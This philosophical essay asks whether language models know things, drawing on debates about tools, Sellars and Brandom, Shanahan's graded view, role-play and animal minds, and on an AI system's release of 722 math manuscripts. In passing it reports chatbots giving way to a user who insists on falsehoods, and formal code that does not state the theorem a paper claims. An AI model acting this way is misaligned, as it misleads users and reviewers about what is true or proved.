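In *LLMs don't know anything*, a two-page letter from 2024, Goddu, Noë and Thompson make the tool argument against Yildirim and Paul's proposal that language models have "instrumental knowledge", roughly the ability to answer well across many tasks. They point out that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use such things, but the things themselves have none. In their view, a language model is more like the map than like the people who design and use it. It performs our tasks and has none of its own, and its answers are true and relevant "only by our lights". They conclude that a model cannot know anything because it is not an agent.

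The letter adds that models lack knowledge "not because they are ignorant" but because they are models. The best reading of this is that "the model knows" is false rather than senseless. If a sentence is senseless, its denial should sound odd too, but "The map does not know the way home" sounds fine, and the argument relies on readers finding it obviously true. "The map is ignorant of the way home" does sound odd, because we call something ignorant only if it is the kind of thing that might have known. Similarly, a stone is neither awake nor asleep, but it is still true that it isn't awake. On this reading, "the model knows" is false of a whole class of things because of a feature they share, so we can ask whether a given system has that feature.

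Hussain, Mata and Wulff complain in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that critics often dismiss language models as "just" predictors of text without specifying what capacity the models lack. This complaint mostly doesn't apply to the letter, which names two missing capacities, a grasp of cause and effect and the ability to act.

### Predicting the traffic light

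The argument about cause and effect uses the example of someone who sees coloured light on a wall, repeatedly changing from green to yellow to red. They can learn to predict that green will follow red, yet may have no idea that a traffic light outside the window produces the colours, or what would make them stop. Goddu and colleagues hold that no amount of prediction from observations can supply the notion of *making* something happen, and that our knowledge of the world rests on this notion.

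The example does show that a traffic light and a projector on a timer could throw exactly the same colours on the wall, so we cannot tell which is responsible just by watching the wall, though we could find out by closing the curtain.

However, the text that a language model learns from, unlike a sequence of colours, is full of reports of what happened when people closed the curtain, stopped the drug or cut the wire. Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer learned it from reports like these, not by running a trial. Goddu and colleagues could reply that human readers already have the concept of a cause because they have acted, while a model has only the words. They cite evidence that children develop the concept through experience of "our own and others' goal-directed actions". But watching someone else flip a switch is observation, so if that helps a child, it is less clear why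 reading about switches could never help a model. Evidence that children acquire the concept in one way also doesn't show that it is the only way.

*From task structures to world models*, by Yildirim and Paul, describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on randomly played games of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. The model was given only lists of moves and learned to predict legal ones. The researchers could then work out the position of every disc from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a different board, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board. In terms of the example, the model had been given only the colours on the wall, but training had produced something inside it that corresponded to the traffic light.

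Othello is a tiny world, and the model needed more than a million training examples. Yildirim and Paul acknowledge that the evidence for models trained on ordinary language was much weaker when they wrote. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box all ten times. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it gave the opposite answer eight times out of ten. One would expect this sort of mistake from a system that had learned which phrases go together but had little grasp of balancing.

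Neither result would change the letter's conclusion. Goddu and colleagues write that even when a model's way of linking words reflects the truth about a subject, this does not justify saying that the model knows the subject. So the traffic light matters less to their case than agency does. The example also supports a narrower claim than the one in the letter's title. If the argument succeeds, it shows that models lack causal understanding. To show that models don't know anything, Goddu and colleagues would also have to show that all knowledge depends on such understanding. They assert this without arguing for it, yet many people know that Canberra is the capital of Australia without any idea of how it became the capital.

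### The reply from Yildirim and Paul

Yildirim and Paul's response in the same journal is subtitled "new ways of characterizing and acquiring knowledge". As the subtitle suggests, part of the dispute is over a term. The letter says they misuse "instrumental knowledge", which psychologists reserve for what a person or animal learns about the effects of its own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. This is a fair point about usage, but Yildirim and Paul had given the term their own definition. The abstract of *From task structures to world models* states that they mean knowledge gained "by using next-word generation as an instrument".

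The letter also quotes their admission that it takes "a leap of faith" to think that language models could recover the causal structure of the world. In the preprint of *From task structures to world models*, this admission comes just before the Othello experiment, which they say makes the leap "a realistic outcome". They think it plausible that a model will gain only a limited or partial grasp of the world in most realistic settings, and they do not claim that models have ordinary human knowledge. The two sides are therefore closer on the facts than the title "LLMs don't know anything" suggests. They disagree about whether something that isn't an agent can have any kind of knowledge.

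### Tools that know things

A thing can be a tool and also know things. When a farmer falls asleep on his cart, the horse takes him home because it knows the way, though the task is the farmer's and he is using the horse to do it. Goddu and colleagues can hardly deny that the horse knows something, since they credit "humans and other animals" with instrumental knowledge in the psychologists' sense. People use hired experts in much the same way. A surveyor who finds out where a client's land ends is doing the client's task for the client's reasons, and she knows where the boundary runs.

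The obvious reply is that the horse and the surveyor have lives of their own, whereas a map has no "destinations to reach or debts to pay". On this version of the view, something with no ends of its own cannot know anything. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set a demanding standard of this kind, on which an agent must sustain itself through its own activity, set its own norms and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They conclude that ChatGPT is not an autonomous agent. A living animal easily meets this standard, but it is hard to see how a chatbot could sustain itself.

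The best reason to think that knowing facts requires answering for what one says concerns error. When a map is wrong, the walker gets lost, but the map is unaffected. Only the walker treats the error as a mistake, so the standard of correctness belongs entirely to the walker. Shanahan made a similar point about the bare model.

This is a good argument about maps, but it is less convincing for agents that test and revise their own work. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026) describes a basic agent in which a language model writes formal proofs and a program called Lean checks each step. Whether the agent stops or tries again depends on whether the proof is right. People chose its goal, but the surveyor's client chose hers too, and that doesn't stop her from finding the boundary. Someone could insist that a goal counts only if the agent would suffer from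 missing it, but that is a claim about what it takes to care about something, and connecting it with knowledge would need a further argument.

Such agents also weaken the argument from the traffic light. An agent that changes one line of a program and reruns it to see whether the fault has gone does the equivalent of closing the curtain. In 2024 Goddu and colleagues wrote that language models "do not really do anything at all". That is still true of a model on its own, but it is hard to say of a system that can book someone a flight.

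They also argue that ChatGPT is a "pretend subject", because its makers built it to seem like a real one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) classes arguments of this type as *etiological*, meaning that they undercut the evidence for a mental state by giving a different explanation of how the behaviour came about. The paper finds that such arguments have force but do not settle the matter. Their force seems to depend on the behaviour. If developers trained a chatbot to sound thoughtful, its sounding thoughtful is poor evidence that it thinks. But a wish to make a machine seem clever does not explain how it proved a theorem that nobody had proved before.

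### Giving reasons and answering for them

The other route goes back to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he wrote that when we call a state knowledge, we are placing it in the "logical space of reasons", the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describing it empirically. Sellars applies this high standard even to simple observations. He thinks a woman who says "This is green" expresses knowledge only if she also knows that her saying so, in conditions like these, is a reliable sign that something green is there. A thermometer is also reliable, but it doesn't meet this standard because it doesn't know that it is reliable.

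Robert Brandom, an influential follower of Sellars, illustrates this with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may identify red things as reliably as a person does. But it does not grasp that a red thing is coloured and not green, and it cannot defend what it says or take it back. Its squawk therefore has no place in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons.

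In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he uses this game to reinterpret the three traditional conditions for knowledge. Suppose Ann says that Ben knows Canberra is the capital. She is doing three things:

- she treats Ben as committed to the claim (in place of the belief condition);
- she treats him as entitled to it (in place of justification);
- she commits herself to it as well (in place of truth).

This explains why it would be strange for her to say, "Ben knows that it's Canberra, but actually it's Sydney." She would be taking back the commitment she made in the first half.

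On this account, too, the claim that a parrot knows something makes sense but is false. It is like the claim that a baby has broken a promise, which is false because the baby has never made one. However, Sellars denies that calling something knowledge simply describes it, so two people who agreed about everything a chatbot does might still disagree about whether to treat it as answerable for what it says.

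Brandom allows that nonhumans, and even nonliving things, could take part in the game of giving and asking for reasons. He asks what would have to be true of chimpanzees, dolphins, gaseous extraterrestrials or digital computers for us to count them among us. But his account excludes the farmer's horse, which cannot justify anything, and it seems to exclude a two-year-old who knows where her shoes are. Many people would sooner give up the theory than deny that she knows. The letter's argument has the reverse result, since it includes the horse and excludes a machine that can argue but has no life of its own. Anyone who wants to use both arguments against chatbots has to explain why they give opposite results for the horse.

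Chatbots pass the parrot test easily. A chatbot that says Canberra is the capital of Australia will also mention that the parliament sits there, deny that Sydney is the capital, and infer that an ambassador to Australia would probably live in Canberra. But it falls short on commitment. It may say "Canberra" in one conversation and give way in the next when the user insists on Sydney, and often nothing carries over between the two. A person who behaved this way would soon lose her standing as someone worth asking.

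When a chatbot gets something wrong, somebody else also has to answer for it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The title of a blog post about an article by Pete Wolfendale describes this in-between position well: *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*.

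These gaps are matters of degree, and some are closing. An agent with a lasting memory can keep track of its claims and correct them later. Whether anyone holds it to those claims depends partly on us, which is awkward for the view. If people began to treat a chatbot's claims as binding, Brandom's account might imply that the chatbot had started to know things, even though nothing inside it had changed.

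### A proof nobody had read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts described progress on 372 problems and that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two relied on the faulty construction.

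Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, though none of the three withdrawn ones did. The post, from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, warns readers to test AI-written code before relying on it, partly because the code may prove something other than what the paper claims. The blog estimates, in a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on a social network for mathematicians, that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

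Suppose a file contains a new, true theorem, code that states exactly that theorem, and a proof that Lean accepts, but no human has opened the file yet. Does anyone know the theorem?

The tool view's best answer is that nobody does, and that the file is like an instrument reading nobody has looked at. An automatic weather station on a mountain records −31 °C on Saturday night, but nobody knows the temperature until a technician reads the record on Monday. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* offers some support for this comparison. It argues that a model's words have no literal meaning, because the model lacks the necessary intentions, but that people can still get knowledge from them. In 1972, Karl Popper discussed a similar case, in which a computer prints tables of logarithms and nobody ever looks up some of the figures. He called those figures knowledge without a knower. Defenders of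 the tool view don't need to go that far, since they can say that the unread file contains information that would become knowledge if somebody read it.

This answer handles some puzzling cases well. An engineer who runs Lean on all the files and sees it accept file 212 knows that whatever file 212 states is true. She still doesn't know the theorem, because she doesn't know what it says. Once she reads the statement and checks that the code matches it, she knows that the theorem is true, though she may not understand any of the proof. Mathematicians are often in this position. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) observes that no researcher can personally verify every result. Understanding may come much later. In *The Mathocalypse*, which discusses the release, Aaronson (2026) looks forward to what mathematicians could do with the new ideas "if and when" they understand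 them.

The tool view likens a language model to a thermometer, but a thermometer doesn't work anything out. Suppose a model proves a theorem, and a mathematician who lives alone proves the same theorem after months of trying, writes the same pages and dies before showing them to anyone. Surely she knew the theorem. On the tool view, her manuscript records something its author knew, while the model's identical manuscript does not. Defenders of the view can reply that she was an agent and the model wasn't. But then the quality of the reasoning makes no difference to whether the model knew the theorem, which is hard to accept about mathematics.

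The comparison with a thermometer also fails when results build on one another, as they did in two of the withdrawn manuscripts. A temperature reading does not depend on the previous day's, but a model can prove a lemma, use it to prove a theorem, and use that theorem to prove another. If nobody reads any of this until the end, the tool view implies that the whole chain of sound reasoning was completed without anyone knowing any step of it. This is not a contradiction, but on this view, if models keep producing proofs faster than people can read them, a growing share of proved mathematics will be unknown to anyone, even while other proofs rely on it.

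The case is just as awkward for followers of Sellars. His phrase about justifying what one says covers two things that the same person usually does: giving the reasons for a claim and taking responsibility for it. Here the model could give the reasons, but only OpenAI took responsibility. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen 2026) reports that the company cautioned at the outset that some results without formal proofs might contain mistakes, and that it withdrew the three that failed. But before anyone at OpenAI had read a proof, nobody there could have explained why one step followed from another. The model could produce those explanations, but nobody held it responsible for anything. If a knower has to do both, nobody knew the theorem until a mathematician had worked through the proof. If being able to give the reasons is enough, the model has a good claim to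 have known it first. If taking responsibility is enough, given that Lean had accepted the proof, OpenAI knew the theorem even though none of its staff had read it.

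## The view that the word applies by degrees as systems become more like us

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, thinks words like "believes" and "knows" can apply to machines by degrees, whereas the tool argument and the argument from Sellars both divide systems into those that can know things and those that can't. In his view, the words apply most naturally to creatures that move about, look at things and change what they say as a result. The more a machine resembles these creatures, the fewer caveats the words need.

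In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan wrote that a bare model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it does at a fundamental level is predict sequences. Some readers took him to mean that a chatbot is just a text predictor and so can never have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) regrets the wording and explains that his subject was the proper use of words, not what models are. By saying that language models do not literally have beliefs, he meant only that it is not always appropriate to use the word "belief" about what a model says, even when it would be if a person had said the same thing.

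This is less of a retreat than it may seem, because a footnote in the first paper already explained "really" as a question of whether we still want to use a word for something once we have learned more about it. But the clarification does soften his "no". When he denies that a simple chatbot really knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, he means that the word would mislead. Similarly, a man may be able to order dinner in Italian but not follow the news. Saying "He speaks Italian" is fine in a restaurant, but would mislead without a caveat if he were applying for a job as an interpreter.

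### Going to look at the pot

If you ask someone whether a pot across the room is full of water, they can walk over, look in, and come back and tell you. Shanahan calls this a "primal scene", in which a person engages with the world, finds something out and adjusts what they do and say. He thinks "belief" and related words originally belong to scenes like this, and he ranks systems by how close they come to it.

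The bare model is at the bottom of the scale. It turns text into probabilities and does nothing else until somebody builds it into a larger system. Shanahan thinks the idea of belief is closely connected to behaviour, so he finds it misleading to use the word for something completely passive.

A chatbot adds software that produces whole answers and takes turns with the user, so it has some behaviour to talk about. Shanahan finds it natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT knows what she does for a living but thinks she wrote a paper he has never heard of. He counts this as speaking loosely. He would keep the caveats even for a chatbot that converses as well as a human, because it can't go and check the pot.

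The next step is a system that takes in images. If a user shows it a photograph of the pot, its answer can depend on that pot, and not only on what people tend to write about pots, although someone else still has to take the photograph. In his first paper, though, Shanahan worried that such a system might say "dog" because there is a kennel in the picture, having learned that dogs and kennels go together. He would be more comfortable with a system that made a guess about the picture, checked it and learned from its mistakes.

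Tools such as a web browser or a programming language remove that limitation for some subjects, because the system can look something up during a conversation and change its answer. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, writes that ways of consulting the world "increasingly legitimise more literal talk of belief".

Systems with a body, either a robot or a figure in a simulated 3D world, are at the top. They can go and look at a pot. But having a body isn't enough, as Shanahan shows with the example of SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model helped a robot do chores. If someone reported a spill, the model suggested actions such as finding a sponge and scored them for usefulness. A separate module used the robot's sensors to judge which actions were possible, and the robot took the action with the best combination of usefulness and feasibility. Shanahan thought that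 a user might say the robot knew a cup was within reach, but that a wise engineer might hesitate to say it really understood the situation, especially if it could perform only a few simple actions in a controlled environment. So a clumsy robot may need more caveats than a capable agent with no body, and the order of the steps is only a rough guide.

### Knowledge without belief

Shanahan thinks it is reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare model, but misleading to speak of its beliefs. This looks like a contradiction if knowing something requires believing it.

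"Knowledge" can mean information that a reader could pick up, or it can mean what someone knows. A medical library contains a great deal of knowledge about the liver in the first sense, but nobody infers that the library knows or believes anything about livers. A reader who comes to know that information must also believe it. Shanahan relies on the first sense when he compares a bare model to an encyclopedia. When speaking loosely, he accepts saying that ChatGPT both "knows" and "thinks" things, but he never says that a bare model knows the capital of Australia without believing that it is Canberra.

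Shanahan couldn't easily say that the bare model knows things without believing them, even if Radford is right that people sometimes do. Radford's quiz contestant at least gives the right date when someone asks him. Shanahan denies that the bare model has beliefs because it doesn't do anything, and this is just as good a reason to deny that it knows anything.

The comparison with a library is weaker when a model produces something new. We call the contents of a library knowledge partly because the people who wrote the books knew those things. When a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, there is no author who already knew the proof.

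### Where the agents of 2026 stand

Agents have improved greatly since Shanahan's first paper. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on public models from November 2026 and finds that their abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR originally found that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months, and the update adds tasks that would take people far longer. Training by trial and error has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

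It would be very hard to finish a long programming task without running the code, reading the errors and changing one's mind about what is wrong. This resembles the scene with the pot. Suppose you ask an agent whether last night's backup file is empty. It opens the right folder, checks the file's size and reports back. If it had said earlier that the backup was fine, it can now correct itself.

Such an agent meets several of Shanahan's conditions, because it acts, can consult something other than its own words, and changes what it says in light of what it finds. It only partly meets a stricter version of the last condition, which requires the change to persist. What an agent finds out doesn't usually alter the trained network, so the agent may repeat an old mistake in a later conversation unless it has kept notes. Most agents also can't look at the pot, because they have no camera and no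 way to get to it.

Agents also do less well when they get no feedback from their surroundings on whether they are right. Newsroom America describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. An agent can respond when a program crashes, but a dull evaluation still runs without errors. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

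Shanahan mentions two further differences that no engineer could remove. Human beings learn language by talking with other people in a world they share, and our understanding of one another rests on a common evolutionary heritage. If the full use of "know" required these, it could never apply to a machine, however capable, or to the visitor from another planet who finds the well and shows its companion the way. The view is better without a requirement of shared heritage, which the clarification doesn't mention.

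### Why a body and not a good record?

One could measure a system's distance from the original use of "know" by how often it is right, instead of by whether it has a body. A robot that walks over to pots and reports on them might see so badly that it is wrong four times out of ten, while a chatbot with no tools might get only one question about capitals wrong in ten thousand. The robot would be higher in Shanahan's hierarchy, but the chatbot would have the better claim to know its subject.

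This is partly because Shanahan writes mostly about belief, and someone can have many beliefs while being wrong about nearly everything. Knowledge also requires truth and justification, and on an externalist view reliability may supply the justification. A system could therefore move up the hierarchy without getting any closer to knowing anything.

Shanahan can still say that a good record isn't enough. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) imagine a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and which can't look anything up or even find out the date. It says the current champions are France, who won in 2018. That answer was right until the day of the final, and afterwards the chatbot had no way of discovering that it was wrong. A system that can find things out is much better placed when the world changes.

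However, this is an argument for being able to find things out, and a body is only one means of doing that. Shanahan himself notes that people check what they say by using their own eyes and ears, consulting Google or a book, asking someone knowledgeable, thinking the matter through or arguing it out with others. Which of these is useful depends on the question. A system needs a camera or something similar to check what is in the pot, but a government website is enough to check Australia's capital, and a proof requires a way of checking the steps. A single hierarchy therefore can't show that an agent may be close to the original use of "know" when the subject is software and far from it when the subject is pots.

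Shanahan could answer that the other ways of finding out all depend on looking, since a child learns what finding out is by looking in pots and cupboards long before she uses a library. That is probably true, but where people learn a word doesn't settle what it applies to. His treatment of consciousness also suggests that a body matters less for knowledge than for consciousness. He thinks tools make it more legitimate to talk about an agent's beliefs but don't strengthen the case that it is conscious, because we still can't meet the agent in a world we share.

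### Does the scale ever give a yes?

At an Oxford colloquium, the philosopher Anita Avramides pressed Shanahan on whether a chatbot could ever take part in our world in the way literal belief and knowledge require. Storrs-Fox reports in *How To Think About Large Language Models* that she argued we need to hear more about what these systems lack before we can judge whether they might one day have it. She also warned that we should not "sell our words cheap" to systems that are merely good enough.

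A gradual scale can still give definite answers. There is no exact height at which a man becomes tall, but a man of two metres is tall. "Know" is a little different, because knowing a fact doesn't seem to come in degrees. Someone can know Canberra very well, but it makes no sense to say that they very much know that it is Australia's capital. Words that don't come in degrees can still have borderline cases. "Chair" is one such word, and a tree stump that hikers sit on is neither clearly a chair nor clearly not one. Shanahan's scale measures how well the word "know" fits, so he doesn't need to say that a chatbot half-knows that Canberra is the capital.

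Shanahan doesn't say when the caveats would no longer be needed. He expects people to settle how to talk about these systems by living with them for a while. On consciousness, he even says that where people reach a consensus, "there is no more to the truth of the matter than that". If the same is true of knowledge, the question of whether an agent knows something can't be answered until people reach a consensus.

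This seems more cautious than his view requires. Whether a caveat is necessary depends on what the speaker means. Suppose an engineer says, "It stopped restoring the backup because it knows the file is empty." The agent checked the file, was right that it was empty, and stopped for that reason. It's hard to see what caveat the engineer should add, though she might need one if she meant that the agent would still avoid the file next week. So even if knowledge comes in degrees, we can already say that an agent knows something in particular cases, even if there is no general answer for "agents".

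### Loose talk that keeps coming true

People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, or that a phone thinks it is in the car park. Daniel Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*, which means making sense of a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it were a rational agent. Shanahan considers it harmless with watches and phones because nobody takes it seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time. Chatbots are less straightforward because, as Shanahan points out, someone who says that ChatGPT thinks Carlos Alcaraz is the Wimbledon champion expects to be able to discuss tennis with it.

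To speak loosely is to use a word without some of the expectations that normally come with it, so the talk becomes less loose as more of those expectations are met. It's silly to tell a watch to try harder, but it's normal to tell an agent to check again, and doing so often works. Shanahan accepts this conclusion and expects that we will increasingly be able to speak of a chatbot's beliefs without implied quotation marks.

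Anyone who says that "the agent knows the file is empty" is only loosely true should therefore be able to name a way the agent falls short of what we expect of someone who knows something. Sometimes this is easy. We expect people who know something to still know it tomorrow and not to give it up just because someone insists otherwise, and chatbots can fail on both counts. But if the agent met every such expectation, it would be hard to say what "loosely" added.

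A critic could answer that real belief also depends on what goes on inside a system, however well the predictions turn out. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that chatbots have "quasi-beliefs". As Berger and Dung (2026) explain the term in *Mask or Mind?*, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, which roughly means that the interpretation helps to explain and predict what the system does. This leaves open whether the system really believes anything. Interpretationists, who think that believing something amounts to being interpretable in this way, would say that quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

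### Playing the part

Shanahan and colleagues also suggest that we treat systems low in the hierarchy, such as chatbots, as playing a role, and apply the mental words to the character. When we say that Hamlet believes Claudius is behind the curtain, we aren't talking about the actor's beliefs. Similarly, a chatbot that gives Paris as the capital of France is playing a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, and that character knows the capital.

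The performance is more like improvisation than a scripted play, as a game of twenty questions shows. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. Unlike a person, it hadn't settled on an object at the start.

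The proposal also helps to distinguish false answers by their cause. If a chatbot is making something up, its answers will vary widely when the user regenerates them. If the network has stored wrong information, the chatbot will keep giving the same wrong answer, as with the one that names France as world champions. If the chatbot is playing a dishonest car dealer, its answers will depend on what each buyer already knows. These distinctions are useful whether or not one thinks that chatbots have beliefs.

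But Shanahan and colleagues go further and write that with a chatbot it is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath. They were writing about models without the later training that turns them into commercial chatbots, and they say it is unclear how far their description applies after that training. They also note that a chatbot could easily write down its chosen object in notes hidden from the user. Many current models reason in hidden text before they answer, so they can choose an object in advance.

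At the colloquium, Rahul Santhanam, a computer scientist at Oxford, raised the more basic problem that playing a role may itself require beliefs and intentions. An actor playing Hamlet, for example, knows that he is not Hamlet. If roleplay does require beliefs and intentions, a reason to deny that a chatbot has them is also a reason to deny that it is playing a role. Berger and Dung avoid this problem by using "roleplay" as a technical term for behaving somewhat like an agent with mental states without having any. Their definition is coherent, but the comparison with actors then explains much less.

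Santhanam also asked where playing at something ends and doing it begins. By Storrs-Fox's account, he thinks a chess computer is playing the game, not just pretending to, and may even know which move is best. The answer seems to vary with the activity. Berger and Dung mention a GPT model that wrote that the thought of speaking to a large group makes its heart race and its palms sweat. The model has no heart or palms, so role-play is a good description. But an actor playing someone who can name any capital the audience asks for, without a script, has to be able to name the capitals. Similarly, a model's character can't answer "Canberra" unless the system has that information. So the claim that only the character knows the capital is much less convincing than the claim that only the character has stage fright.

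Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for something that stays the same when a language model changes roles. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether". They used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a statement was true. When prompted to play a character, the models took on the character's identity completely, but the probe's readings suggested that their internal record of what is true had changed little. The probe rated false statements that the character would have believed as closer to true than ones he would have rejected, but still as more false than true.

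Training had a larger effect, which depended on how thorough it was. The researchers scaled the probe's readings so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After they trained their larger model on 300 in-character answers for each figure, the score for the period's falsehoods rose by only 0.05. When the researchers challenged the model ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."), it defended the falsehoods 14% of the time. A more thorough method, which trained the character's outlook into the model, raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended the falsehoods 62% of the time.

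Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probe may be detecting something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Shanahan and colleagues can also accept the result for prompted characters, since they allow that a network stores information that the character may contradict. But it is harder to say that the thoroughly trained model is playing a part, because it usually stands by what it says and its internal activity has shifted in the same direction. Shanahan's later view, which expects the gap between role-play and the real thing to close gradually, fits this result better than the phrase "all the way down" does.

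## The view that the ordinary word already applies to animals and to models

Shanahan's scale starts with people and works outwards, but everyday speech doesn't reserve "know" for people. We say that a dog knows the sound of its owner's car and that a horse knows the way home. The fourth answer to the Canberra question takes such talk literally and holds that the word, in its ordinary sense and without caveats, already applies to many animals and to some language models. Philosophers were arguing about whether animals know things long before chatbots existed.

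### A dog at the wrong tree

Norman Malcolm, a student and friend of Wittgenstein, gave the best-known example in his 1972 lecture *Thoughtless Brutes*. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would be right. He denied only that the dog *has the thought* that the cat is up there, because he believed that having a thought requires language. If the cat had gone up the oak, it would have been just as natural to say that the dog knew where it was.

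Donald Davidson disagreed in *Rational Animals* (1982). He pointed out that the oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and asked whether the dog believes the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. For a person, the question usually has an answer, because people have many other beliefs about trees and their ages. For the dog, it is hard to say what would make either answer right.

Davidson's main argument concerns error. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, then empty the pocket and find none. You are surprised because you notice the difference between what you believed and how things are. He thought that having any belief requires grasping this difference, and that a creature can grasp it only by talking with others about a world they share. He concluded that a dog, which can't talk, has no beliefs.

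The second step is the weak one, and Davidson admitted that he didn't know how to prove it. Small children are a problem for the first step. Until about age four, most fail the standard tests of whether they understand that someone can have a false belief, yet a three-year-old who goes to the hall for her shoes surely believes they are there. The dog can also correct a mistake without having the concept of one, by changing trees if it hears the cat in the maple.

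Davidson's argument is hard to use against machines, because chatbots are good at what he says dogs can't do. A chatbot can explain the difference between believing that Sydney is the capital and Sydney being the capital. In a later essay on Turing's test, however, Davidson argued that an interrogator who sees only text, and not how the words connect with things, can't tell what a machine means by its words, or whether it means anything. This objection resembles Shanahan's worry about the bare model, and it has less force against an agent that acts on what it writes.

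### Plovers and fruit flies

Scientists had their own version of this dispute. An essay in the magazine Asterisk recounts how early enthusiasts credited animals with almost any mental ability. In 1882 George Romanes described scorpions as attempting suicide. Later a horse called Clever Hans impressed crowds by tapping out the answers to sums, until an investigation found that he was reading the faces and posture of the people who asked. Behaviourists reacted by banning talk of animal minds, and by the mid-twentieth century it was taboo. In 1960 Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees fishing for termites with sticks, and researchers have since found evidence of complex cognition in crows, octopuses and honeybees. Most scientists now regard the ban as too strict.

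Hilary Kornblith builds a theory of knowledge on this science in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002). One of his examples is the piping plover, a shorebird that leads intruders away from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing. Carolyn Ristau found that plovers watch whether the intruder is following, and that they react more strongly to people who have previously behaved threateningly near the nest. A plover's beliefs and desires are enough to explain what it does on a particular occasion. But to explain why plovers have these abilities at all, we must also suppose that their ways of forming beliefs usually produce true ones, because otherwise the birds would lose their chicks. Kornblith concludes that knowledge is reliably produced true belief, and that it is a *natural kind*, a category that, like gold, exists in nature however we classify things.

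On this account, unlike Sellars's, the farmer's horse knows the way home. It is less clear whether chatbots know anything. Training selects for whatever produces good answers, which is roughly parallel to the selection that shaped the plover. But whether something belongs to a natural kind depends on what it is really like, and resemblance can mislead. *Deflating Deflationism* gives the example of kelp, which people took for a plant until biologists found that it isn't one. If knowledge is a natural kind, chatbots may similarly turn out not to have it, and the way we talk about them couldn't rule this out.

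In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Carrie Figdor considers biologists who write that fruit flies decide, or that neurons anticipate a reward. She thinks these remarks are literal, and that each verb refers to the same thing as it does when applied to people. Bennett and Hacker would call the remark about neurons nonsense. Others would treat such remarks as metaphors, or as technical uses that merely share a spelling with the everyday word. Figdor's best support comes from a mathematical model of decision-making in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the decider then acts. The model accounts for how fast and how accurately people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, and it also fits fruit flies choosing between two strengths of a smell.

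This is a better reason for using a word literally than scientists' convenience. It also sets a demanding standard for "know". Nobody has a mathematical model of knowing that fits both a person who knows Canberra is the capital and a chatbot that says so. Figdor's argument shows how the word might be literally true of chatbots, but someone would have to develop such a model, as others did for "decide".

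The animal cases refute the claim that "know" makes sense only of human beings, but they don't show that the word applies to machines. Plovers and dogs have senses, needs and a common ancestry with us, and any of these might be why the word applies to them. The word doesn't depend on having a brain like ours, since birds have no neocortex and bees have hardly any brain, but it might still depend on being alive and having to find food.

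### Belief as a means of prediction

Interpretationism, which Dennett did most to develop, offers a way across this gap. His intentional stance is a method for predicting what something will do. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act sensibly on both. People predict one another this way, and chess players predict chess computers this way too. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in great variety is a believer in the full sense, and that there is no further fact about whether it really believes.

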